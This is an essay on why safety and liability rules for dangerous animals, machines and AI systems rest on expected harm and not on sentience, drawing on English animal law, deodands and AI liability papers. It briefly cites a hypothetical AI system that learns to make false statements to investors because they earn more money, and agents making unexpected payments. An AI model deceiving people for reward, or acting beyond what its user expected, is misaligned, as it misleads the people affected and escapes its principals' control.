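# Why regulating dangerous things does not depend on whether they are alive: animals, machines and tools in AI risk policy

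## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Governments regulate many dangerous things without deciding whether those things are alive or can feel. In Great Britain, a person who wants to keep a tiger at home must get a licence from the local council under the Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976. The Act was a response to public worry about big cats kept as pets, according to Ashford Borough Council's *Wild Animals And Zoos*. A vet must inspect the premises, the enclosure must be escape-proof, and the keeper must have insurance against any damage the animal does. An employer who runs a power press, a machine that shapes metal between heavy tools, has comparable duties under the Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998. A competent person must examine the press and its guards at least every twelve months, or every six if the press has anything other than fixed guards. Neither law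 requires anyone to decide whether the tiger or the press has a mind.

Lawyers and policy writers have applied this observation to artificial intelligence. They claim that governments can regulate AI systems for safety without settling whether any of them is conscious, and that the rules should bind the people and companies behind a system. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure for AI agents, describes a debate in which some people deny that AI systems have any inner life and others hold that a few of them are conscious today. The question is still open, and waiting for an answer could delay regulation for a long time.

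The list of animals attached to the 1976 Act suggests that its drafters chose them for their danger rather than their sentience. It includes tigers, widow spiders and a family of scorpions, though little is known about what the spiders and scorpions experience. It omits the domestic cat, although the evidence that cats can suffer is far better than the evidence for scorpions. Sentience does seem to matter elsewhere in the Act, which requires the keeper to supply suitable food and bedding and enough room for exercise. These conditions protect the animal from its keeper, and they make most sense if the animal can suffer. The claim about AI concerns the kind of protection the Act gives neighbours by requiring an escape-proof enclosure and insurance.

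### Life, sentience, agency and legal personality

People who say that a machine has "come alive" or "has a mind of its own" may mean any of several things. Being alive, in the biological sense, means feeding, growing and reproducing. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences such as pain or pleasure. A bacterium is alive but, on the usual view, not sentient.

Agency is the capacity to pursue goals and choose actions without step-by-step direction. A thermostat is at the bottom of the scale. A controller that receives a target temperature for an office block and works out when to run the boilers, open the vents or lower the blinds has a little agency, though nobody supposes it has feelings. Current AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a user's behalf, have much more. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, distinguish the power to set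 the goal, which the human user keeps, from the power to find the means, which the user hands to the system. The system may then recruit other AI systems or make payments in ways the user did not expect.

All of this describes behaviour. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, applies the word "want" to AI systems in a purely behavioural sense, because it helps people predict what a system will do. This usage leaves open whether the system feels anything when something blocks its goal.

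Legal personality is the status of being able to hold rights and duties, to sue and be sued. A dog has life, feelings and goals but no legal personality, so anyone it bites has to bring a claim against a human being. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) describe in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* how most legal systems divide the world into subjects, which hold rights and duties, and objects, which do not. Lawyers trace the harm an object does back to a subject, whether the object is a dog or a car. AI systems count as objects wherever the law has ruled on the matter.

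Unlike a dog, a company can own property, sign contracts and go to court, even though it feels nothing. Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, counts the Dutch East India Company among the first modern companies to receive this status.

| | Alive | Sentient | Agency | Legal personality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | yes | no, on the usual view | very little | no |
| Dog | yes | yes | yes | no |
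| Building controller | no | no | a little | no |
| Company | no | no | yes, through its staff | yes |
| AI agent | no | disputed | yes | no |

Because companies are persons in law, some writers treat legal personhood as only a practical tool. A bioethicist writing in Undark (2026) argues that personhood allocates rights and accountability and should imply nothing about anyone's inner nature. This view fits companies better than human beings, whom the law, according to Alexander and colleagues, recognises as persons because of what they are, such as their having dignity. Sentience could therefore matter a good deal to whether a being deserves rights, even if it made no difference to how securely that being should be confined.

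### Kinds of control, and where a duty can fall

Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, discusses a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning. The robot has passed rigorous tests, and nobody can find out why it hurt the child. A court could still find the injury foreseeable, because a robot that shares rooms with a small child might hurt the child somehow, however small the chance. But defendants who took every reasonable precaution have not breached their duty, so they would owe the family nothing.

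Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for harm even after taking reasonable care. Scherer (2016), in *Digital Analogues (Intro)*, illustrates the traditional common-law rule with a farmer whose pet wolf escapes and kills two of a neighbour's chickens. The farmer owes compensation even if the wolf had always been tame. If the pet had been a Chihuahua, the neighbour would generally have had to show that the owner knew that dog was dangerous. The law treats the two animals differently because wolves as a kind are more dangerous, even though both animals may be equally sentient.

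Safety regulation applies before any harm occurs, through licences, design standards, inspections and bans. Under British rules, for example, nobody may use a power press beyond the fourth hour of a shift unless someone appointed by the employer has tested every guard and signed a certificate. An employer who skips the test has broken the rules even if no worker is hurt.

Some branches of law do depend on a state of mind, but it is a person's. The Law Commission imagines a company whose AI system writes to investors unsupervised and learns to make false statements because they bring in more money. The relevant offence requires knowledge or recklessness, so a court would have to look for these in the company and might find neither.

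Each of these controls needs someone to carry the duty. For the tiger, this can be the keeper, whom the 1976 Act defines as whoever possesses the animal. If the tiger escapes, that person remains its keeper until somebody else takes possession of it. The duty can also fall on the user, such as the employer who runs the press, or on the maker. European product liability law lets an injured person claim against the producer of a defective product. The Law Commission notes that one purpose of this law was to place responsibility on those in the supply chain best able to reduce the harm and insure against it.

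In principle the duty could also fall on the machine, but English law does not currently allow this, because an AI system has no legal personality and nobody can sue or prosecute it. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, started from this premise in its July 2026 legal statement on AI harms, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026). An employer is ordinarily liable for wrongs that an employee commits at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. But Whittaker (2026), in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, explains that on the Taskforce's reading nobody can be liable in this way for an AI system, since only a legal person can commit the underlying wrong. Legislators could change the law. The scheme in *Law at the Speed of AI* would allow obligations to attach to the AI agent itself if the law ever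 recognised it as a person.

### The argument in steps

The argument from tigers and presses to AI runs as follows.

1. Safety rules answer to the harm that one can expect from a thing, and to who is able to reduce that harm.
2. Neither of these depends on whether the thing is sentient.
3. An AI system is a dangerous thing of this kind.
4. So safety rules for AI should fall on people, meaning users, keepers and makers, and not on the AI system.

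Expected harm is the probability of each possible injury multiplied by its severity, added up over all the injuries that might happen. If a better fence cuts the chance that a tiger escapes in a given year from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand, and an escape would do the same damage as before, the expected harm from escapes falls by a factor of a hundred. The duty to build the fence goes to the keeper because the keeper is the person who can build it.

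The irrelevance of sentience is easiest to see where regulators have written the rule down as arithmetic. Under OSHA's *Mechanical power presses*, the standard of the American workplace safety agency, an employer may protect workers with a sensing device that stops the press when a hand comes too close. The distance between the sensing field and the point where the tools meet must be greater than

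D = 63 inches per second × T,

where 63 inches per second is a fixed figure for the speed of a human hand and T is the time the press takes to stop. A press that needs a quarter of a second to stop therefore needs a gap of more than 15.75 inches. The speed of the hand and the stopping time settle the matter.

Animals are a less simple case because their feelings affect their behaviour, and a frightened tiger may well be more dangerous than a calm one. This is consistent with the argument, because the fear matters to the neighbours only through the behaviour it produces. If two tigers behaved identically in all circumstances and only one of them felt anything, they would still need the same fence.

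Agency is harder to leave out of the argument. A system that chooses its own means is harder to predict, which changes the expected harm, and harder to control, which changes who can reduce that harm. The second step concerns only sentience, so someone can accept it and still hold that agency matters a great deal to how safety rules should work.

Writers compare AI to several kinds of dangerous things. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) likens a user who releases an AI agent to someone who releases a wild animal, and an essay in Noema adds a comparison to blasting with dynamite. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) begins with old cars, refrigerators and guns, for which people usually hold the operator responsible and sometimes, if the product doesn't meet its specification, the manufacturer. It treats autonomous AI as the harder case, in which responsibility may become too diffuse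 to have any effect.

Ayres and Balkin (2024) make nearly the whole argument in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They write that AI programs "are not the responsible actors" and that the people who design, deploy and use them are. Courts should therefore hold those people to standards of reasonable care and risk reduction, or to strict liability where that would apply to a human doing the same work. Replacing a human agent with an artificial one should not reduce anyone's duty. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a practical reason for the same conclusion, because companies might escape blame by attributing their failures to an AI "agent".

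Ayres and Balkin rely partly on the premise that AI programs lack human-like intentions and have no liberty for the law to protect, a premise they limit to current programs. The argument about tigers does not need that premise, because it would put the duty on people even if an AI system turned out to be sentient. A tiger's keeper likewise has to pay for the fence even though the tiger is sentient.

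### Two senses of "user-focused"

Writers sometimes call rules of this sort "user-focused", which can mean two things. In the broad sense, user-focused rules bind people rather than machines, so they include rules about how a company trains its models. In the narrow sense, they bind the operator rather than the maker, as a speed limit binds the driver and not the car company. The four steps support user-focused rules only in the broad sense. Whether the operator or the maker should carry a particular duty depends on which of them can reduce the harm.

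Some critics of user-focused rules have only the narrow sense in mind. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, object to blaming individuals for harms that companies are better placed to prevent. They cite OpenAI's small notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which leaves users to check answers that are presented with confidence. But they accept that a lawyer who files invented cases deserves a penalty. Ayres and Balkin would largely agree, since they compare a language model that defames someone to a defectively designed product and put duties of care on its designers as well as on careless users.

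Reed and colleagues explain why the choice between operator and maker is awkward for AI. A developer knows the limits of its model but not what people will do with it, while a user knows the task but may not know how the model is known to fail. Often another firm between them adapts the model for a particular trade. Reed and colleagues would keep the main responsibility on the regulated user, such as a bank, and give the firms further up the chain a share that reflects what they know and control.

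The Taskforce's statement divides liability in a broadly similar way. According to Whittaker's summary, careless users and developers of narrowly targeted applications are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, whereas developers of general-purpose models will mostly escape liability for uses they could not foresee. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does on its own.

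## Dangerous animals: why the keeper pays whatever the animal intended

Writers who compare an AI agent to a wild animal borrow from a branch of law that English judges developed over centuries and Parliament rewrote in 1971. Under this law, the keeper of a tiger pays for the harm it does, even if the keeper took every precaution and the tiger meant no harm.

### The scienter rule

Lawyers called the old rule scienter, from the Latin for "knowingly", because it depended on what the keeper knew. A keeper who knew that an animal was dangerous had to pay for the injuries it caused, however carefully he had kept it. Courts presumed that the keeper of a wild animal knew it was dangerous, and did not let him prove otherwise. If the animal was tame, as Mulheron explains in *Liability for animals* (2016), the injured person had to prove that the keeper actually knew of its "vicious propensity". Knowledge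 held by another member of the household could be enough. In one case, a father was liable because his nine-year-old daughter knew what the animal was like.

Courts classed animals as wild or tame by kind. Elephants, bears, zebras and monkeys were wild, while dogs, horses and bees were tame. In 1940 the Court of Appeal had to decide which camels were, after one at a zoo crushed the hand of a visitor who was feeding it apples. An expert testified that camels everywhere live under human control and carry people or goods. The court classed camels as tame, and the zoo owed the visitor nothing because it did not know that this camel had ever bitten anyone.

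Lord Esher explained how the law sorts animals in an 1890 case about a performing elephant that had attacked someone. *Lewis v. Oeming* (1983), an Alberta Court of Queen's Bench decision about a tiger, quotes his judgment at length. He reasoned that generations of experience had shown sheep, horses and dogs to be mostly harmless, and the law had adopted that conclusion. Nobody had comparable experience of elephants in England, so anyone who kept one did so "at his peril", and this elephant's clean record did not help its owner.

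### The frightened elephant and the amiable tiger

A harder case for the rule came before the Queen's Bench Division in *Behrens and Another v. Bertram Mills Circus Ltd* (1957). The claimants were a husband and wife, each no more than three feet tall, who were on show in a funfair booth next to the circus. According to the Casebriefs entry on the case, a trainer was leading the circus's six Burmese elephants past the booth to the ring when a dog, brought in against the circus's rules, frightened them. The elephants stampeded, and the booth fell and badly injured the wife.

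Bullu, the elephant at the centre of the case, was tame and had shown no wish to attack anyone. Her trainer was there, and the circus had forbidden dogs. Mr Justice Devlin still held the circus liable, because he had to ignore Bullu's tameness and treat her as if she were a wild elephant. He thought that if a wild elephant had stampeded through the funfair, anyone hurt by falling timber would plainly have had a claim.

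Devlin gave the example of a person who wakes in the night to find an escaped tiger on the bed and has a heart attack from the shock. The keeper would be liable even after showing that the tiger's intentions were "quite amiable". Similarly, somebody who sees a loose tiger at a funfair and falls over while running away should have the same claim as somebody the tiger attacks. Devlin added that it was not practicable to bring mens rea, the criminal law term for a guilty mind, into the law of animals.

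His remark about mens rea supports the rule on the ground that courts cannot find out what an animal intends. If that were the only reason for the rule, a reliable way to read animal minds would undermine it. His example of the tiger is more useful to the general argument about sentience, because the tiger is assumed to be friendly and the keeper still has to pay for the heart attack.

The Alberta case shows how hard it can be to prove what an animal intended. Hector, a Siberian tiger bottle-raised by the staff of a game farm, shared his enclosure with a black Labrador and had never attacked anyone. One night in 1977, after some of the summer workers had poked sticks at him and thrown a cap into his enclosure, a 20-year-old colleague unlocked the gate to fetch it. Hector, who by then weighed 400 pounds, fractured the man's skull and broke his arm. The man's lawyer argued that the teasing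 had caused the attack. The judge could treat this only as a possibility, because nobody could know what had been going on in the tiger's mind. He did not need to know to dismiss the claim, because Hector had never escaped, the farm had not been careless, and the man had brought the injuries on himself.

### The Animals Act 1971

By this time Parliament had replaced scienter in England and Wales. In the House of Commons debate on the new law, one member called the old rules "one of the most intricate, complex and uncertain branches of our common law" (Hansard, 1970). The *Animals Act 1971* put two rules in their place, one for dangerous species and another for all other animals.

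Section 6 defines a dangerous species by two tests. First, the species must not be commonly domesticated in the British Islands. Second, its full-grown members must be likely to cause severe damage unless restrained, or any damage they do cause must be likely to be severe. A tiger meets both tests. A horse can kill a person, but it fails the first test because horses are commonly domesticated in Britain.

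Under section 2(1), the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species is liable for any damage it causes, however careful the keeper was and even if they did not realise the animal was dangerous. The keeper has a defence if the damage was wholly the victim's own fault or if the victim voluntarily accepted the risk, and trespassers usually have no claim. But employees do not count as having accepted the risks that come with their job.

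Mulheron could find no reported case under section 2(1) in the 45 years after the Act. Escaped tigers are rare, and nearly all the litigation is about horses, dogs and cattle. Under section 2(2), which covers these animals, the injured person must prove three things.

1. The animal was likely to do this kind of damage if nobody restrained it, or the damage was likely to be severe if it happened.
2. The danger came from characteristics that the species does not normally have, or has only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
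3. The keeper knew of those characteristics.

"Likely" here means only "reasonably expected". A characteristic unusual for the species might be the terror of farm machinery that made a horse called Sebastian hard to control on the road, or a dog's habit of attacking people carrying handbags. A characteristic that appears only in particular circumstances might be the aggression of a cow that has just calved, or of an Alsatian guarding a scrapyard at night. The third condition keeps some of the old scienter rule, but a keeper need not know anything bad about the individual animal. Knowing that horses in general bolt when terrified is enough.

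Judges dislike this subsection. One appeal judge called it "grotesque", and another compared reading it to fighting through thickets. Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving Things 256* (2025) describes a case about a fall from a horse in which the judge noted that the subsection had been criticised for fifty years. Most of the difficulty comes from the second condition, and the leading case on it was decided by a single vote.

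### The horses on the dual carriageway

Just after midnight in August 1996, Hossein Mirvahedy was driving home from the Devon hotel he managed when a horse ran into his car, seriously injuring him. The horse was one of three that Andrew and Susan Henley kept in a field about a mile away. Something had terrified the horses, but nobody found out what. They had pushed over an electric fence and a wooden one, then fled up a track and along a minor road to the dual carriageway.

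Mirvahedy's negligence claim failed because the trial judge found that the Henleys had fenced the field properly. His claim under section 2(2) also failed at trial but succeeded in the Court of Appeal. The Henleys then appealed to the House of Lords, which decided *Mirvahedy v Henley* in 2003.

Two of the three conditions were no longer in dispute. A horse loose on a fast road is likely to do severe damage if it hits a car, and the Henleys knew that horses bolt when sufficiently alarmed. Their horses had done what any horse would do after such a fright. The remaining dispute, over the second condition, was whether this made the behaviour normal, so that the keepers owed nothing, or whether it was something horses do only in particular circumstances, so that the keepers had to pay.

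Three of the five judges took the second view and held the Henleys liable. Horses do not normally crash through fences and gallop for a mile, but they do when badly frightened, and the second condition covers characteristics of this sort. The trial judge had pointed out that, on this reading, the condition might exclude nothing, because all behaviour happens at some particular time and in some particular circumstances. Lord Nicholls, in the majority, answered with the example of a cow that stumbles and falls on someone. The injury would probably be severe, but it would be due to the cow's weight, which cows have at all times. The condition therefore excludes some accidents, though not many.

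Lord Nicholls also set out the policy arguments on each side. One is that people who choose to keep an animal they know to be dangerous in some circumstances should bear the risk. The other is that the ordinary risks of common animals are part of everyday life, and everyone should accept them unless somebody has been careless. He left the choice to Parliament. Both arguments are about how to divide a loss between people, and neither depends on how much horses feel.

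### Fear, viciousness and provocation

*Mirvahedy* may seem odd evidence that the animal's mind is irrelevant, since the Henleys lost because their horses had panicked. A later case that Mulheron describes strengthens this objection. A driver slowed to 15 miles an hour to pass a horse called Chance, which a rider was walking along the verge. Chance showed no sign of panic but moved into the road and hit the car, and the Court of Appeal held that the keeper was not liable. The obvious difference between the two collisions is that the horse in *Mirvahedy* was terrified.

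The courts have had to decide how frightened an animal must be for its keeper to be liable. In *Sofia Schoultz v Vicki Ball & Ors* (2022), before the High Court of Justice, a young woman suffered a severe brain injury when her taxi hit a mare on the A3 in Surrey before dawn. Her lawyers said that the mare had panicked, while the owner's lawyers said that it had probably wandered out through a gap in the fence. When pressed, the claimant's barrister suggested that "any level of fear" would do. The judge rejected this, relying on Lord Hobhouse's explanation in *Mirvahedy* that horses ignore obstacles only when something has seriously frightened them, and that severe damage becomes likely only then.

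As with the frightened tiger, the horse's fear affects the keeper's liability only through the behaviour it causes. A panicking horse runs through fences and into traffic, while a mildly frightened one does not. If a horse stood trembling in its field, it would suffer a great deal, but its keeper would not be liable under the Act.

"Vicious propensity" seems to require malice, and the old common law may have come close to requiring it. Lord Nicholls thought that, among tame animals, scienter might have covered only those inclined to attack, and not those that did damage in other ways. The 1971 Act has no such restriction. American law dropped it too, since the traditional rule there covers a domestic animal that is "not vicious" but has abnormally dangerous tendencies that its owner knows about. Section 1 of the Animals (Scotland) Act 1987 uses no mental terms at all. Its test is whether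 the "physical attributes or habits" of a species make its members likely to injure people severely, kill them or do material damage to property.

Foreseeability also matters in ordinary negligence claims. A Great Dane weighing twelve and a half stone bounded up to a runner in a Leeds park and knocked him down a slope, breaking his ankle. The owner was not liable, because the dog had never jumped up at anyone and he had no reason to expect it. In an earlier case, seven Jack Russell terriers bit an infant more than a hundred times. No one could cite a similar attack by the breed, but the owner knew that his dogs roamed and scavenged as a pack, and the court held that he should have foreseen the danger to a small child. The Great Dane was apparently being friendly and the terriers were not, but both decisions depended on what the owner could have foreseen.

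In the animal cases, provocation matters because of the victim's conduct, not because it excuses the animal as it sometimes excuses a person who loses control. Lord Esher made an exception for injured people who bring the harm on themselves, and the 1971 Act has a similar defence for damage that is wholly the victim's fault. In a case from 1900, a visitor to a pleasure ground walked into a stable and petted a zebra, which kicked him. The court said the visitor had been meddling, and the owner did not have to pay. It did not discuss whether the zebra had a good reason to kick.

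### Why the keeper pays without fault

None of this explains why the keeper of a tiger should pay even after taking every reasonable precaution. The fullest discussion comes from the United States, where the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the common law called Restatements. In *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, Kenneth Simons (2009) found six reasons for strict liability in the draft of the third Restatement on accidents. They apply in varying degrees to wild animals, dangerous pets, straying livestock and blasting with explosives.

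One reason for strict liability is that it can make people more careful. Negligence law already encourages care, but a careless person may escape liability if nobody can prove the carelessness. An explosion, for instance, can destroy the evidence that the blaster used too much dynamite. Simons finds this argument weak, and so does the Restatement. When negligence is hard to prove, a court can infer it from the accident itself or make the defendant prove that he was careful.

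Strict liability can also influence whether people keep a tiger in the first place. Suppose that a tiger is worth £5,000 a year to its keeper, after paying for food, a proper fence and everything else that reasonable care requires. Suppose also that a careful keeper still faces one chance in a hundred each year that the tiger will escape, and that an escape would do £800,000 of damage on average. The expected harm that remains is

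0.01 × £800,000 = £8,000 a year.

Suppose a tiger is worth £5,000 a year to its keeper but, even when kept carefully, can be expected to do his neighbours £8,000 of harm a year. Under a negligence rule, a careful keeper owes nothing for an escape, so he keeps the tiger, and he and his neighbours together lose £3,000 a year. Under strict liability he can expect to pay the £8,000 himself, so he has a reason to give the tiger up. A circus that valued the same tiger at £9,000 a year would keep it, pay for the harm and still be £1,000 a year better off. Strict liability therefore discourages keeping tigers only where the expected harm is greater than the benefit.

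A court could in theory make the keeper pay without strict liability, by ruling that keeping a tiger is itself careless. But Simons points out that judges and juries are badly placed to decide whether someone should carry on an activity at all, and under strict liability they don't have to.

The calculation assumes that the keeper can pay. Someone with only £100,000 to lose would face an expected payment of 0.01 × £100,000, or £1,000 a year, and would still gain £4,000 by keeping the tiger. This is a good reason for the compulsory insurance in the 1976 Act. An insurer that covers the whole risk has to charge at least £8,000 a year, so the keeper pays for the full risk through the premium. The Restatement's drafters were less enthusiastic about this argument, and thought it was oversimplified in Judge Richard Posner's version, in which strict liability prompts owners to consider getting rid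 of the animal. Simons counts the argument among the plausible reasons.

The other four reasons concern fairness. The Restatement puts most weight on the fact that very few people own tigers, so an owner exposes the neighbours to a risk that they do not impose in return. Dog owners, by contrast, expose one another to much the same small risk. Simons accepts the idea but notes that the law does not follow it consistently, since cars endanger pedestrians who never drive, yet American courts do not hold drivers strictly liable.

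The owner also gets the benefit of the tiger while other people bear the risk. Simons finds this argument persuasive too, but he has trouble saying which benefits count. Everybody benefits from being free to own a tiger if benefits are defined broadly, and if they are defined narrowly, even the owner of an ordinary dog enjoys a benefit that the person it bites does not share. The Restatement justifies gentler treatment of dogs by the companionship they provide, and Simons asks whether the boxer Mike Tyson's pet tiger might provide companionship too.

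Simons rejects only one of the six, the Restatement's idea that in some accidents the defendant's activity is practically the sole cause. For example, a cow wanders into a neighbour's garden and tramples it while the neighbour does nothing. But the damage also depends on the garden being there. A driver who has a heart attack and hits a pedestrian is also, in this everyday sense, the sole cause of the injury, yet does not and should not owe compensation without fault.

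The last reason is the community's sense of fairness. People accept familiar risks more readily than strange ones, and American courts have held keepers of wild animals strictly liable since at least the mid-nineteenth century. Simons gives this sense of fairness some weight but thinks judges and scholars must look for the principles behind it.

To apply any of these six reasons, a court might need to know how often tigers escape, how much damage they do, how many people keep them or who benefits, but it would not need to know whether tigers have experiences. Simons's doubts do not change this, because his main complaint is that the reasons would also justify strict liability for ordinary dogs, since any dog might bite. About half of American jurisdictions have imposed such liability for dogs by statute. He suspects that lawmakers accept strict liability most easily where it costs little.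 Almost all the harm that tigers do is foreseeable, so making their owners pay for the rest adds little to what they owe, whereas the same rule could be a substantial burden on the owners of ordinary pets.

### The sleeping bear

The keeper of a dangerous animal is strictly liable only for the kinds of harm that make the animal dangerous, such as mauling and biting. The second Restatement, the predecessor of the one that Simons examined, gives the example of a tame bear. If the owner leads the bear along a public road and it mauls a passer-by, the owner must pay, whatever precautions he took. If the bear escapes, falls asleep on the road and is hit by a careful motorist in the dark, the owner is liable only if he was negligent in letting it escape. The second accident has nothing to do with what makes bears dangerous, since a sleeping cow would create the same hazard.

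The sleeping bear's owner escapes strict liability, but not because the bear had no hostile intentions. Devlin's friendly tiger had none either, and its keeper would still have had to pay for the heart attack, because terror is a natural result of finding a tiger in the bedroom. English law may be harsher to the bear's owner than American law, since section 2(1) refers to "any damage" that an animal of a dangerous species causes.

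The third Restatement also excludes strict liability for injuries to people who approach the animal for some benefit of their own. If an escaped zoo lion injures someone who lives nearby, the zoo is strictly liable, but a visitor who came to see the lions has to prove negligence, as does a vet who takes in a dangerous dog for treatment. The rule that applies depends on what the injured person was doing there, even if the animal behaves the same way in each case.

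A rule based on the kind of animal will sometimes be unfair to an individual. Hector's owner would have been strictly liable if the tiger had escaped, despite its good record. The law can also single out types within a species. Under the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, as Mulheron notes, the owner of an unregistered dog of a prohibited type commits an offence, and the penalties include prison and seizure of the dog. The case for such a law depends on how well a dog's type predicts serious attacks. If it predicts them badly, the law will burden the owners of harmless dogs and miss dangerous dogs of other types, and this criticism does not depend on what dogs feel.

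### What people owe to the animal

The £8,000 in the tiger example counts only harm to people and their property. It would be the same if the tiger were miserable behind the fence. The Animals Act 1971 gives almost no weight to an animal's welfare. Someone who detains a stray horse must give it reasonable care, food and water, and is liable for any damage to it if they don't. But if nobody claims the horse within four days, ownership passes to the person who detained it, who may then sell it or have it destroyed.

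Animal welfare law is concerned with what the animal goes through. The Scottish Government's *Prevention of harm* explains that suffering includes mental suffering, so it is an offence in Scotland to terrify or infuriate a protected animal unnecessarily. A police horse may well be frightened during a riot, but this would not normally count as unnecessary suffering, because the horse is there to protect people or property. In *Mirvahedy* the horses' terror mattered because it sent them into the traffic, whereas under welfare law it would matter even if they had stayed in their field.

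Laws about danger and laws about welfare cover different animals. The Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976 lists animals that are dangerous to people. The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 set up a committee to report on whether ministers have properly considered how their policies affect the welfare of animals as sentient beings. The 2022 Act covers vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives, and crustaceans such as crabs and lobsters. A person therefore needs a dangerous-animal licence to keep one of the listed scorpions, which the 2022 Act does not cover, but not to keep a lobster, which it recognises as sentient.

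## Machinery: from forfeiting the object to guarding and inspecting it

Courts have sometimes put animals on trial. In June 1494, officials in France arrested a young pig for killing a baby whose parents had left it alone in its cradle on Easter morning. As Wilson (2024) recounts in *Governing "Things"*, witnesses testified under oath, and the judge sentenced the pig to hang near the public gallows so that "an example may be made and justice maintained". The hanging could not deter other pigs, though their owners might have learned from it.

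Wilson traces such trials to an impulse to answer pain with pain, whether or not the target can understand it. The Persian king Xerxes had the waters of the Hellespont whipped after a storm destroyed his bridge. As late as 1926, Kentucky put a stray German shepherd in the electric chair for the attempted murder of a child.

The book of Exodus combines punishment of the animal with something close to the scienter rule. If an ox gores a person to death, the people must stone the ox, and its owner goes unpunished. But if the owner had been warned that the ox had a habit of goring and had not kept it in, he must die as well.

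### How deodands worked

England had a milder custom, the deodand, meaning a thing to be given to God. After a sudden death, a coroner's jury of local people decided how the person had died. If an animal or a movable object had caused the death, the jury could name it a deodand and value it. The Crown, or a local lord who held the right from the Crown, could then take the thing or its value in money.

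Kirton-Darling's *Searching for pigeons in the belfry* describes a drunken Londoner who fell from the top of a stair in the thirteenth century. The jury valued the stair at sixpence. In Bedford in 1272, a man climbed into a church belfry to look for two pigeons and fell through an opening. The jury there chose the ladder he had climbed, although it played no part in his fall.

Lawyers tried to set rules for deodands. Lord Campbell, who wanted Parliament to abolish deodands, described some of these rules to the House of Lords in 1845, according to Hansard. If a man fell while climbing the wheel of a stationary wagon, the Crown took only the wheel. If the wagon was moving, the Crown took the wagon, the horses and the load. A ship was forfeit if someone fell from it into fresh water, but not if they fell into salt water. The owner's conduct made no difference. If someone borrowed a man's sword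 without permission and killed with it, the owner still lost the sword.

Wilson treats the deodand as a way of assigning blame to objects. Kirton-Darling is more doubtful, because nobody charged the object or put it on trial. The jury used the object to explain how the person had died, and the owner sometimes kept it and paid instead. On this view, the burden already fell on a person, even when the jury named an object such as a ladder.

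### The railways and the Acts of 1846

By the 1840s, juries were using deodands to punish careless owners. Campbell complained that this was the reverse of the law, because juries found a deodand when there had been gross negligence but not when the owner was blameless. Railway companies were the most prominent targets. A legal magazine reported that awards had risen in 1840 to £500, £800 and then £2,000.

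On Christmas Eve 1841, a train on the Great Western Railway ran into a landslide at Sonning, and nine people died. The company had placed the third-class coaches close to the engine, and the heavy goods wagons crushed them. The jury attached "great blame" to the company and imposed a deodand of £1,000, despite the coroner's reluctance. *The Times* reported that friends of the dead would receive £100 each, but the lord of the manor, who was supposed to receive the money, wrote to the newspaper that it might not belong to him. Kirton-Darling reports that the company's accounts show payments for the hospital bills of the injured, but apparently none for the deodand.

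Large deodands rarely survived a challenge in court. A death caused by culpable negligence was manslaughter, to which the law of deodands did not apply. If a jury recorded negligence as its reason for a large deodand, the Court of Queen's Bench could therefore quash it. Thomas Wakley, a radical MP and the coroner for Middlesex, consulted the Attorney-General before relying on a £2,000 deodand against a railway company that had kept on an employee guilty of serious misconduct. The Attorney-General thought it would stand, but the court quashed it.

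Deodands had still done some good. In 1825, the widow of a hairdresser run over by a coach in London received £50, the jury's valuation of the coach and horses. In 1833, a jury apparently persuaded a shipowner to support a dead man's widow by threatening him with a deodand. Campbell conceded that the threat might make coach and railway companies more careful. These benefits came from pressure on the owner. Naming the object as the cause of death added nothing to them, and it tied the penalty to the object's price. In strict law, a death caused by a rope might cost its owner ten shillings and a death caused by a locomotive many hundreds of pounds, however careful either owner had been.

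The alternative was to let the family sue, but English law did not allow it. A railway company owed damages to a passenger it negligently injured, but owed nothing to the family of a passenger it negligently killed. Lord Brougham complained, according to Hansard, that this rule was based on the idea that a life was too valuable for any sum to compensate for its loss. Campbell thought deodands were absurd, but he would not abolish them unless Parliament created a right to sue at the same time. Lord Denman, the Lord Chief Justice, agreed that the two measures belonged together, saying in a debate recorded in Hansard that deodands were then the only security against deaths from reckless conduct.

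Parliament passed both measures in August 1846. The new claim, under what became known as Lord Campbell's Act, made the careless party pay and based the payment on the family's loss. According to Hansard, Campbell told the Lords that juries could now award large sums against companies that economised on rolling stock or hired incompetent people to run their lines.

The results disappointed many families. Judges required proof of financial loss, and poor families often could not afford to bring a claim. Workers fared especially badly, because the courts held that they had accepted the risks of a job by taking it. One MP had warned that deodands at least gave the poor cheap and quick compensation, and Kirton-Darling thinks he had a point. The change shifted the focus of the law from the object to the person at fault, but it did not guarantee that this person would pay.

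### Fencing machines in factories

Deodands and wrongful death claims applied only after someone had died, but Parliament had already begun to require factories to take precautions against injury. The Factory Act 1844 required the occupiers of textile mills to fence the gearing that carried power from the engine to the machines, along with certain flywheels and hoists. Government inspectors could enter the mills and prosecute occupiers who broke the rules. Mill owners campaigned against the fencing duty and won a partial relaxation in 1856, but later Acts extended the duty to other industries and to dangerous parts of machinery in general.

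Courts then had to decide which parts were dangerous. In *Hindle v Birtwistle* (1897), a case about shuttles that flew out of looms, the court held that a part is dangerous if one can reasonably expect it to injure someone when it has no guard. The court added that one should allow for how often workers are likely to be careless, so inattention near a loom was a reason to guard the loom as well as a fault in the worker.

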